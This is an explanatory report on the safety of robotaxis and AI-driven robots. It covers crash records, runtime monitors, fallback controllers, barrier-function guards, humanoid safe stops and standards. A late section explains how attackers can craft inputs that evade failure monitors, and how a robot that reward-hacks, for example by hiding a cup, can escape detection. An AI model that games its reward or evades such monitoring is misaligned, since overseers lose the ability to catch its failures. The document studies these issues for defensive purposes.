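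Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute. If 20 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 120 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and the next one will wait six minutes, probably while blocking a junction. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem. The power cut was a common-cause failure because it both disabled the signals and overloaded the staff meant to help cars deal with them.

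### Tesla, Zoox and Avride

Less information is available about other operators. Amazon's Zoox recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after one of its robotaxis in Las Vegas wrongly predicted that an approaching car would keep moving. In December 2025, it recalled 332 more because they could cross the centre line near junctions.

NHTSA is investigating 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas involving Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for cars ahead and hit stationary objects. According to the *Dallas Observer*, a safety driver was on board every time, so human supervision did not prevent these crashes, as in Tempe. NHTSA wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", which describes the driving but does not identify the technical cause.

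Tesla started paid rides in its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin in September 2026. Within hours, NHTSA began investigating how Tesla had certified a car without manual controls, according to The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026). The investigation is not evidence of bad driving. A separate petition alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones. This allegation is unproven, and is supported by one complaint to the agency, three social media reports and three video links, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*.

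### One flaw in every car

Waymo's cars run the same software, so a row of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead those behind it, whereas a second human driver might read it correctly. Of the 13 construction-zone cases in the June recall, five happened on 19 April and seven on 18 May, which would be very unlikely if the mistakes were independent.

Suppose human drivers and robotaxis both enter a closed lane in 1% of encounters, and 100 of each pass every closure. If the human drivers err independently, an average of one enters the lane at each closure. If the robotaxis are identical and the layout alone determines their behaviour, all 100 enter at one closure in every 100 and none enter at the others. The road workers at that one closure are in far more danger than they would be with human drivers.

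An operator can also intervene across its whole fleet at once, while there is no comparable way to correct a bad habit among human drivers. Waymo restricted all 3,791 vehicles on the day of the San Antonio flood. It installed the school-bus repair across the fleet in 12 days, without anyone having to bring a car to a garage.

But the school-bus flaw had arrived through the same channel. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, or roughly 18 million between mid-September and mid-November. Twelve citations over that distance is one per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a million-mile test before release would have had about an even chance of producing no such case.

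Showing that a repair has worked also takes time. By the $3/n$ rule, Waymo would need to drive 4.5 million miles without a citation, which takes just over two weeks, to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 45 million miles, or more than five months at the same pace. These figures are rough, because citations miss many incidents and few miles pass near a school bus. They still show why a company can announce a repair in good faith long before anyone can know how well it works.

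### How do robotaxis compare with human drivers?

Incident counts need to be compared with the distance driven to show whether robotaxis are dangerous. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but the rate per million miles was falling. For example, if a fleet drives four times as far and its crash rate falls by a quarter, it has three times as many crashes.

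In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities. They counted crashes regardless of fault and adjusted for the areas where Waymo drives most. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% less frequent for Waymo, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%. Injury crashes were 96% less frequent between vehicles at junctions and 92% less frequent with pedestrians.

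Waymo employees wrote the study, which is a reason for caution, but the crash reports are public, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions two independent analyses, by Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI*, that support Waymo's conclusion.

Another objection is that researchers adjust the human crash rate upwards, because drivers don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which means multiplying the reported number by 1.47. Even if that adjustment were entirely wrong, a reduction of 80% would still be 71% without it.

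The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic brakes. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars led to two liability claims for injuries over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected at the average rate for human drivers. Waymo still had 90% fewer such claims than people driving recent models. Nobody has made an equally good comparison with drivers who are always sober and attentive.

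Research that mixes different kinds of automation is less favourable. In 2024, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,133 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were about five times as high at dawn and dusk and twice as high when turning. The study is weak evidence about driverless taxis because its data included cars with driver assistance, where a person was still driving, and because comparing crashes with other crashes can't give a rate per mile.

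According to Waymo's own more recent figures, reported by Potter, its cars have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The evidence that they cause fewer injuries on city streets is strong, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker, because deaths are too rare to compare precisely even after 270 million miles. The study by Kusano and colleagues doesn't establish how safe the cars are on freeways, because it ended before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public.

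### Safer on average, worse at a row of cones

An overall crash rate is an average over situations, weighted by how often each one occurs. If $q_k$ is the share of miles driven in situation $k$ and $c_k$ is the crash rate there, the overall rate is

$$c = \sum_k q_k\, c_k$$

Suppose human drivers cause 4 injury crashes per million miles everywhere, while a robotaxi causes 0.8 in ordinary traffic but 100 in construction zones, which make up one mile in a thousand. The robotaxi's overall rate would be 0.999 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 100, or about 0.9. Per mile, it would cause 78% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall but 25 times as many in construction zones.

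These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because people and software tend to fail for different reasons. Drunkenness, phone use and impatience cause many crashes by human drivers but don't affect robotaxis. However, a person who sees an unfamiliar arrangement of cones still understands that workers may be behind it, which software may fail to infer.

The collision with a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 is harder to classify. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports. That removes about 88% of the car's kinetic energy, and Waymo argues that an attentive human would have hit the child harder. But a careful driver who saw children, a crossing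 guard and double-parked cars might already have been going slower than 17 mph, so the car's fast reaction doesn't show that it was cautious enough beforehand.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a crash. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* describes a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged incidents, including robotaxis running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic and passing within inches of pedestrians. Waymo called most of them isolated. The analysis gives no rate per mile and no matching count for human drivers, who do all of these things too. None of the 13 construction-zone cases in the June recall appears in an injury-crash rate, because nobody was hit. If workers had been in those lanes, the same driving could have injured them and changed the rate.

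## Can monitors and guards contain the failures of a learned component?

Nobody can yet verify a large learned component the way engineers verify a stop circuit, so developers surround it with simpler programs. A runtime monitor checks the component in use and raises an alarm when people should not trust its output. A guard changes or replaces any command that would break a limit engineers set in advance. Unlike adversarial training, both leave the component itself unchanged.

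### Four signs that a robot is failing

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup into a bin, but its gripper has closed without grasping the cup. A monitor could check for this failure in several ways.

One signal a monitor can use is the model's confidence. OpenVLA and π0-FAST produce each movement as a series of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list, and calculate a probability for each entry. A low probability for the chosen token suggests low confidence. But a network can also be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data, as the classifier was when it labelled a shoe as a cup.

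A monitor can instead compare several answers, from different models or from one model sampled repeatedly. If five of ten sampled movements go left and five go right, something may be wrong, or there may be an obstacle with a good path on either side. Agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right, since models often share mistakes.

Out-of-distribution detection measures how far the current situation lies from earlier data. The monitor stores the model's internal features, the lists of numbers it calculates from its inputs, for many past runs. It then finds the $k$ stored features $e_j$ nearest to the current features $e$ and averages the distances:

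$$d(e) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert e - e_j \rVert$$

A large distance means that the situation is unfamiliar, but it may still be harmless.

Developers can also train a small network on the learned component's internal features, recorded during runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. The network learns which features accompany failure, whether or not the situation is new.

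*SAFE* (2025) compares these approaches on simulated tasks that the monitors were not trained on. The table gives the chance that a monitor scores a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Signal | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the least likely token | 54% | 69% | – | – |
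| Disagreement among ten sampled movements | 65% | 75% | 75% | 68% |
| Distance from earlier runs | 69% | 85% | 70% | 71% |
| Small network trained on internal features | 73% | 80% | 73% | 85% |

Confidence was the weakest signal. The trained network had the best average, but its lead over the distance method came mostly from SimplerEnv. The distance method also used failed runs, comparing the distance to them with the distance to successful ones. Sampling ten movements instead of one slows π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST by 2.2, while the trained network adds less than a millisecond.

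The trained network also did best on a real Franka arm, in 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each. In the examples shown, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm this late can save the rest of the task, but it can't prevent the initial failure. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to warn earlier by adding a network that predicts the features that will follow the robot's proposed action and estimates the risk of failure from them. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning in simulation and on real robots.

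### How conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold

A monitor produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. Conformal prediction derives that threshold from past successful runs. Suppose a developer records the highest score in each of $n$ successful runs and accepts false alarms in a share $q$ of future successful runs. The threshold is the recorded score at position

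$$\lceil (n+1)(1-q) \rceil$$

when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. With 99 runs and $q$ at 5%, this is the 95th score. If the next successful run resembles the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The argument works for any score, even a bad one.

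Scores often change during a task, for example when the gripper touches the cup. *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore describe a threshold that varies with time, also calculated from successful runs.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so even a useless monitor that produced random scores would meet it.

It also requires exchangeability, meaning that the new run could swap places with any recorded run without changing the probabilities. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, so the guarantee is weakest in unfamiliar conditions, where people most need the monitor. Suppose the scores of successful runs follow a bell curve, and a new lamp raises all of them by one standard deviation. False alarms rise from 5% of successful runs to 26%. If the lamp instead lowers the scores by the same amount, false alarms fall to 0.4%, but the monitor may miss more real failures.

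### Early warnings and false alarms

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for warning signs just before OpenVLA fails. They covered part of the simulated camera image with a black rectangle, which cut successful runs from 57 to 17 out of 100. They then trained a linear classifier to recognise the last steps before a failure from the activity in one of the model's 32 layers.

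In failed runs, the formula ranked a step from this final period above an earlier step 97% of the time. Ranking steps by how much the actions for slightly altered images disagreed did so 49.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. When Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead of covering it, the same formula scored 69%. It would probably score below 97% on new runs, because the training and test runs shared their tasks, starting positions and random seed.

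Even this formula raised 3.3 warnings per run on unaltered images. Some may have been correct, since 43 of the 100 runs without a rectangle failed. But if each failure accounts for one warning, almost 2.9 warnings per run are still unexplained.

A low error rate per check can still produce many false alarms. A monitor that checks a robot ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of them raise a false alarm, the operator gets 36 false alarms an hour. If the robot fails twice an hour and the monitor catches both failures, only 2 of the 38 alarms are real, and the operator may soon start to dismiss alarms. Limiting false alarms to one per eight-hour shift requires a false-alarm rate of one in 288,000 checks.

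Waiting for three alarms in a row would help only partly, because images a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and often cause the same false alarm.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the robot responds. A brief pause may do little harm, but dropping a tray would be worse than most of the failures the monitor is meant to prevent. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore proposes judging a monitor together with its intervention. The method returns a robot and its policy to a saved state, tries different responses, and compares their consequences by the time the task is complete. An accurate alarm has little value if the robot can no longer recover, or if it would have recovered by itself.

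### A simple controller in reserve

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an architecture with three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simpler controller that engineers consider safe, and a monitor that switches between them. The learned policy is the unverified controller and normally runs the machine. The monitor switches to the simpler controller when the machine gets close to a limit.

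*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. The system predicts the aircraft's path, and if a collision is near, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The manoeuvre is crude, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly, and it works the same way whether a pilot or a neural network was flying.

The monitor can leave the learned controller in charge only in states where the backup could still reach safety after one more bad command. Switching earlier than necessary interrupts useful work. Engineers have to work out this boundary separately for each machine.

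When a monitor can switch control from a learned controller to a backup, engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this design limits the learned controller's authority but leaves the controller itself unverified.

### Keeping a safety margin above zero

Switching abruptly between controllers can be rough, so some guards intervene gradually. A control barrier function assigns each state of the machine a safety margin $h$, which is positive when the state is safe and zero at the limit. The guard permits only commands for which

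$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. A large margin may shrink quickly and a small one only slowly. When $h$ reaches zero, it may not shrink at all. If the condition always holds, then

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\, e^{-\alpha t}$$

so a margin that starts above zero never falls below it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory and applies it to cars and to a robot walking on stepping stones. The guard usually selects the permitted command closest to the one the main controller requested.

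Take a car moving at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that can slow it by $b$ = 6 m/s². It needs $15^2/(2 \times 6)$, or about 19 metres, to stop. If the brakes respond after half a second, it covers another 7.5 metres first, for a total of 26.25 metres. Let $D$ be the distance that will remain when the brakes respond, $v$ the speed and $a$ the acceleration, which is negative during braking. Then

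$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \dot h = -v\left(1 + \frac{a}{b}\right)$$

and the guard's condition becomes

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, the car at 15 m/s has these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 23.75 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 13.75 m | −0.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 3.75 m | −4.5 m/s² |
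| 26.25 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² |

At 50 metres the planner may still speed up. At 40 metres the guard requires gentle braking, and at 26.25 metres it requires full braking.

The guarantee can fail if the numbers in it are wrong. If a wet road halves the available deceleration to 3 m/s², the car needs 45 metres to stop. A car that first brakes 26.25 metres from the obstacle would hit it at 10.6 m/s.

### A pilot who tried to break the limits

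The best physical test of such a guard comes from an aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed one in a modified F-16 fighter jet and flew it in September 2024. A diving jet can't stop at a minimum altitude, so its current height is a poor measure of its margin. The guard instead simulates a backup manoeuvre, here a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the margin from the closest the aircraft would come to a limit on the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

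$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how close to the limit the blending starts. When the margin is large, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the pilot has almost full control, but as the margin shrinks $\lambda$ rises, reaching 1 at the limit, where the backup takes over completely.

Singletary and colleagues set limits on altitude, position and g-force, the load that acceleration puts on the pilot. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. They report success in all 14 test scenarios. The guard handled the g-force limit by simply capping the command, and the measured g-force exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded with a slight lag.

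These tests matter for learned policies because the guard's calculation doesn't depend on why a command is dangerous. A pilot who deliberately flies at a limit is a demanding substitute for a policy that an attacker has deceived or flawed training has spoiled. But the aircraft had accurate data on its altitude and position, and the researchers had fixed the limits in advance, whereas a robot has to detect most of the objects it must avoid.

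### Obstacles missing from the data

In the braking example, $D$ comes from the sensors. If perception misses a pedestrian, the guard calculates a large margin to the next detected object and approves the planner's command to continue. The same error makes the planner and the guard fail together, so perception is a common cause of failure.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the guard its own way of finding obstacles. A hand-written program separates LiDAR points on the ground from points on anything that sticks up from it. The program doesn't need to tell a cyclist from a van, because the car should avoid both. If it finds an obstacle in the car's path that the neural detector has missed, the car brakes.

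Because the program uses geometry, the researchers could calculate the distance at which it is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height. For the rear of a saloon car, the maximum safe speed was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), assuming braking at 7.5 m/s² and almost no delay before braking. The stopping distance at that speed is about 21 metres. A half-second delay would lower the maximum safe speed to about 14.4 m/s.

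The researchers ran 2,400 driving simulations, some with the obstacle deleted from the neural detector's output. Below the safe speed, the runs with a deleted obstacle ended the same way as runs in which the car braked from the start. On recordings from real Waymo cars, an automatic comparison found that the program had detected 7,402 of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to an obstacle that the program had split in two, leaving no real misses. All the recordings came from clear weather, and people who had designed the system made the final judgments.

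Such a check would have removed one problem in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, where the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed. The car was travelling at 44 mph (19.7 m/s), above the guaranteed speed, but earlier braking would still have reduced the force of the impact.

The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it depends on LiDAR points, which an attacker's laser can remove. The researchers also limited the guard's authority. If the neural detector finds a deer ahead, the guard releases the brakes even if the car will hit it, because the planner may have chosen that collision to avoid a worse one with another vehicle.

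No sensor can detect a person it has no line of sight to. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary account of the collision in Santa Monica. A student got out of a queued car and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead, into the path of a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph. According to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge.

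A guard can prepare for this by treating every blocked view as if a person might step out of it. With 6 m/s² of braking and half a second of delay, a car at 17 mph needs 8.6 metres to stop. If a child could appear 5 metres ahead, it could go no faster than about 12 mph and still stop in time. Driving that slowly past every parked car would be safer for children, but few passengers or other drivers would accept it everywhere.

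### When stopping is the hazard

A guard also needs a safe state to put the robot in. Cutting the power works for the caged arm, but a walking humanoid would fall over and could hit someone nearby. Its safe state is standing still and balanced, which requires working motors, sensors and software.

Ding, Cui and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). The Siemens researchers built a work cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid, with a light curtain and a safety controller that sends a wireless stop signal. In a conventional cell, the final step in a stop is a pair of contactors that cut the power. Their calculated dangerous failure rate is 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The humanoid's cell relies instead on the balancing policy, for which nobody has a failure rate.

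Stopping also takes longer. The robot itself needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, and the researchers put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds. But their limits for the individual parts of the chain add up to nearly 1.3 seconds if the wireless link fails and the robot must wait for a time-out. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.8 to 2.0 metres in that time, and the robot may also be walking towards them.

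How long the robot takes to stop depends on where it is in its stride. With both feet on the ground, it can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air, it first has to put that foot where it can regain its balance. Braking too hard can make it fall. The researchers interrupted communication in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill all twelve times, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

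Other designs from 2026 estimate whether the robot can still stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) replayed a humanoid's states in a simulator, triggered a fixed stopping routine from each, and recorded whether the robot ended up standing safely. A network trained on these results predicts the chance of a successful stop. If that chance falls below a threshold, the robot starts the routine while a safe stop is still possible. They also tried the monitor on a physical G1 robot.

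*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a fallback for when a humanoid robot can no longer stop upright. Two networks estimate whether an upright stop is possible. If either estimate indicates that it isn't, the joints switch to damping, which resists movement and softens the fall. In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement, although it had been trained only on walking and running. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s, but stopping became much less reliable between 2 and 3 m/s.

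The two networks wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that would fail, and 99.78% of the stops they approved succeeded. If these figures describe the same runs, the networks approved only about two thirds of the stops that would have succeeded. In the other third, the robot would let itself fall when it could have stayed upright. That may be the right balance when a person is nearby, but the unnecessary falls could damage the robot.

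A robot can also move into a position that needs no balancing. In September 2026, Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a humanoid meant to work near people without the barriers earlier models needed. It detects people nearby and stops or sits down if necessary, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The article also warns that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

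Stopping can also be dangerous for a car in fast traffic, because another vehicle may run into it if it stops in its lane. Pulling over to the roadside is usually better, but it requires working perception, planning and steering. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was pulling over after its perception had failed, so a maneuver meant to reach a safe state caused further injury.

### Help from a distance

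When a driverless car is unsure, it can send a question to a person. Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each answer takes 30 seconds, the agents can handle 140 requests a minute, or one from each car every 21 minutes. That may be enough on a normal day, but not during an event like San Francisco's power cut.

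US Senator Edward Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies about their remote staff in February 2026. None disclosed how often these staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much the safety record depends on them. Connection delays also varied, and Markey's office concluded that each company decides for itself how much delay is dangerous. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 7.5 metres during a half-second delay, before the remote worker starts to react. Remote help is therefore poorly suited to preventing an imminent collision. Tesla nevertheless lets remote staff drive its robotaxis directly, and is the only one of the seven to do so, according to SOFX's *AV Companies Hid Their Human Backstop From the Public, Senate Report Finds* (2026).

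Remote staff are more useful once the car has stopped. After the collision in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

But remote staff also give wrong answers. Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because the Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after an agent gave it a wrong answer. A developer could let remote staff make a car only more cautious, but the car would then stay stopped whenever it mistook an ordinary parked bus for a school bus, which is the kind of situation where it most needs help.

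### Which failures do these measures catch?

Guards with their own source of information offer the most protection against adversarial attacks. If a printed patch makes an arm swing towards a worker, the guard still limits the arm's speed and reach, because it calculates them from the joint sensors rather than the camera. The F-16 tests support this, since the pilot was trying to break the limits. The arm may still drop the cup, because doing so breaks no limit. A collision guard also won't stop a vehicle from braking for a false stop sign, because braking is what the guard itself would do in an emergency.

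Monitors are less dependable against an attacker who knows how they work. The plain black rectangle that Mahato and Ren tested was not designed to avoid detection, but such an attacker can search for a pattern that both deceives the policy and keeps the alarm score low. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used this approach to defeat ten published methods of detecting adversarial images.

Reward hacking is harder for a monitor to detect, because the bad behaviour is what the policy learned to do. A robot that hides a cup behind the bin may be confident, consistent and close to its training data. A monitor trained on labelled failures could recognise this behaviour if people supplied the labels, but if the labels came from the judge that rewarded the robot, the monitor would learn the same mistake. There is little direct evidence either way, because most of these monitors were used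 with OpenVLA and π0, which learned by imitation and had no reward to exploit.

A guard stops the hacks that break a physical limit. It could have kept the humanoid's waist away from its 45° stop, or capped the strain on the fusion reactor, if an engineer had thought to specify those limits. It would not have stopped the Franka arm from opening the wrong drawer, which breaks no such limit.

For out-of-distribution errors, monitors have the most evidence behind them. *SAFE* shows that they can detect many failures on new tasks, although the drop from 97% to 69% in Mahato and Ren's experiment suggests that a new kind of disturbance can weaken them badly. Guards help when the error leads towards a limit they can measure, such as an obstacle that a neural detector has missed. But a guard that checks only distances and braking would not stop a car from driving through a closed freeway lane, as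 in the Waymo case, because the car can pass between the cones without coming near a collision.

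## How do safety standards and regulators treat learned components?

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for electronic faults, offers little help when a car misreads cones and drives into a closed freeway lane, because the car may have no broken part. Since 2020, standards bodies have published three documents on such failures. None is a law, but carmakers can require suppliers to follow them, and courts and regulators can use them to judge whether a developer took reasonable care.

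### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when a system works as built. They can come from an incomplete specification, for example if nobody decided what the car should do about a person pushing a bicycle, or from a component that doesn't perform well enough, such as a camera facing low sun. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

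| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | A pedestrian in dark clothes crosses at night, and tests show that the car often stops too late |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered a pedestrian on stilts, but the car would stop | Nobody has considered a pedestrian carrying a mirror, and the car would not stop |

Engineers shrink the known hazardous group by improving the car or by narrowing its operational design domain, the conditions in which its developer intends it to work. Test drives, simulation and accident reports move scenarios from the unknown groups to the known ones. The developer can release the car once the remaining risk from both hazardous groups is low enough by criteria that the developer must set and justify.

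Nobody can count unknown scenarios directly, but I. J. Good published a way to estimate how often they will occur in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a car has had $n$ encounters with pedestrians, and $N_1$ kinds of encounter happened exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next encounter is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

If 200 kinds of encounter appear only once in 100,000 encounters, about one in 500 future encounters will be of a new kind. A car that meets 50 pedestrians a day would have a new kind of encounter about every ten days. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide encounters into kinds, and it doesn't measure how many of the new ones are dangerous.

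ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Developers have to write requirements for their data sets, look for gaps and labelling errors, and keep monitoring the component after release. The written requirements partly answer Koopman's objection that a data set takes the place of a requirement, because a reviewer can now check the data against them. The reviewer still can't read the trained network, and the document sets no minimum accuracy.

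Regulators are at an earlier stage. A United Nations working group on AI in vehicles is cataloguing risks, and carmakers and suppliers have submitted a list of 14, covering stages from specification to monitoring in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, requires a safety case for an automated vehicle. The law firm Sidley describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). UL 4600 lists topics that the argument must address but doesn't prescribe a technology or a pass mark.

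For a robotaxi that drives at up to 50 km/h in one city, the main claim might be that it won't hit a pedestrian whom a careful driver would have avoided. The part about the detector could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a pedestrian 40 metres away leaves room to stop, even on a wet road | Braking tests | People who step out closer than that |
| The test data represent the city's streets | Counts by weather, light, age and clothing | Kinds of pedestrian that nobody thought to count |
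| The detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 | 30,000 test encounters without a miss | The result applies only to similar encounters |
| A LiDAR check catches most remaining misses | Tests of both systems together | Pedestrians whom both systems miss |
| Monitoring will reveal mistakes in the argument | Limits on near misses that trigger a review | Misses that nobody notices |

The second claim is the weakest, and the third depends on it. If a share $u$ of real encounters is of a kind absent from the test data, and the detector misses a share $m$ of those, the upper bound on its overall miss rate becomes

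$$(1-u)\,\frac{3}{n} + u\,m$$

If one encounter in 500 involves an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian and the detector misses 10% of these, they add two misses per 10,000 encounters, which makes the bound three times the claimed rate. Testing more pedestrians of familiar kinds lowers only the part of the bound that comes from those kinds.

The people who write a safety case usually also want to sell the product. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because those involved assumed an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. UL 4600 is meant to prevent such failures by requiring an independent assessment and measurable indicators that show when a claim no longer holds.

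### Factory robots, humanoids and household robots

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in February 2025 (*Robotics — Safety requirements*, 2025). The new edition specifies how reliable safety functions must be, including those that stop the robot or limit its speed, and adds cybersecurity requirements. It has no requirements specific to learned components, so a manufacturer can let a VLA choose an arm's movements if conventional safety functions keep people out of danger. ISO says the standard does not cover places open to the public.

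ISO 10218 doesn't fit a humanoid in a factory well, because it doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks also excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*.

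The committee is still reviewing the draft. ZDNet Korea reports that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US-based Association for Advancing Automation, expects publication around May 2028, three years after the project's approval. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and its published scope doesn't mention learned components. This omission matters because a humanoid's safe state may depend on a learned balancing policy, and Ding and colleagues had no failure rate for one. A separate ISO group has started work on data sets for humanoids.

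A revision of ISO 13482, which applies to home robots, is awaiting final approval, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the South Korean policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticises the draft for setting no limits and proposing no test methods, though it covers hazard identification and risk assessment. Two manufacturers could both follow it and sell robots that differ greatly in safety.

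### European law and "self-evolving" machines

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace the 2006 directive that machinery sold there must currently meet. Under the new rules, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could cause a hazard. A machine may not change its own settings or rules while learning if the change could be dangerous. A machine that has "self-evolving behaviour" and works with some autonomy must also keep to its defined task and movement space. Its safety software must be able to record data about its decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

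According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess any safety component with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also the far more common ones that stop learning before sale.

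Suppose a neural network uses camera images to stop a robot arm when a person approaches, and its parameters never change after sale. On the broad reading, an outside body has to assess it. On the narrow reading, it is grouped with other devices that detect people, which a manufacturer may assess itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The danger to the person is much the same under either reading, because a network with fixed parameters can also fail to detect them.

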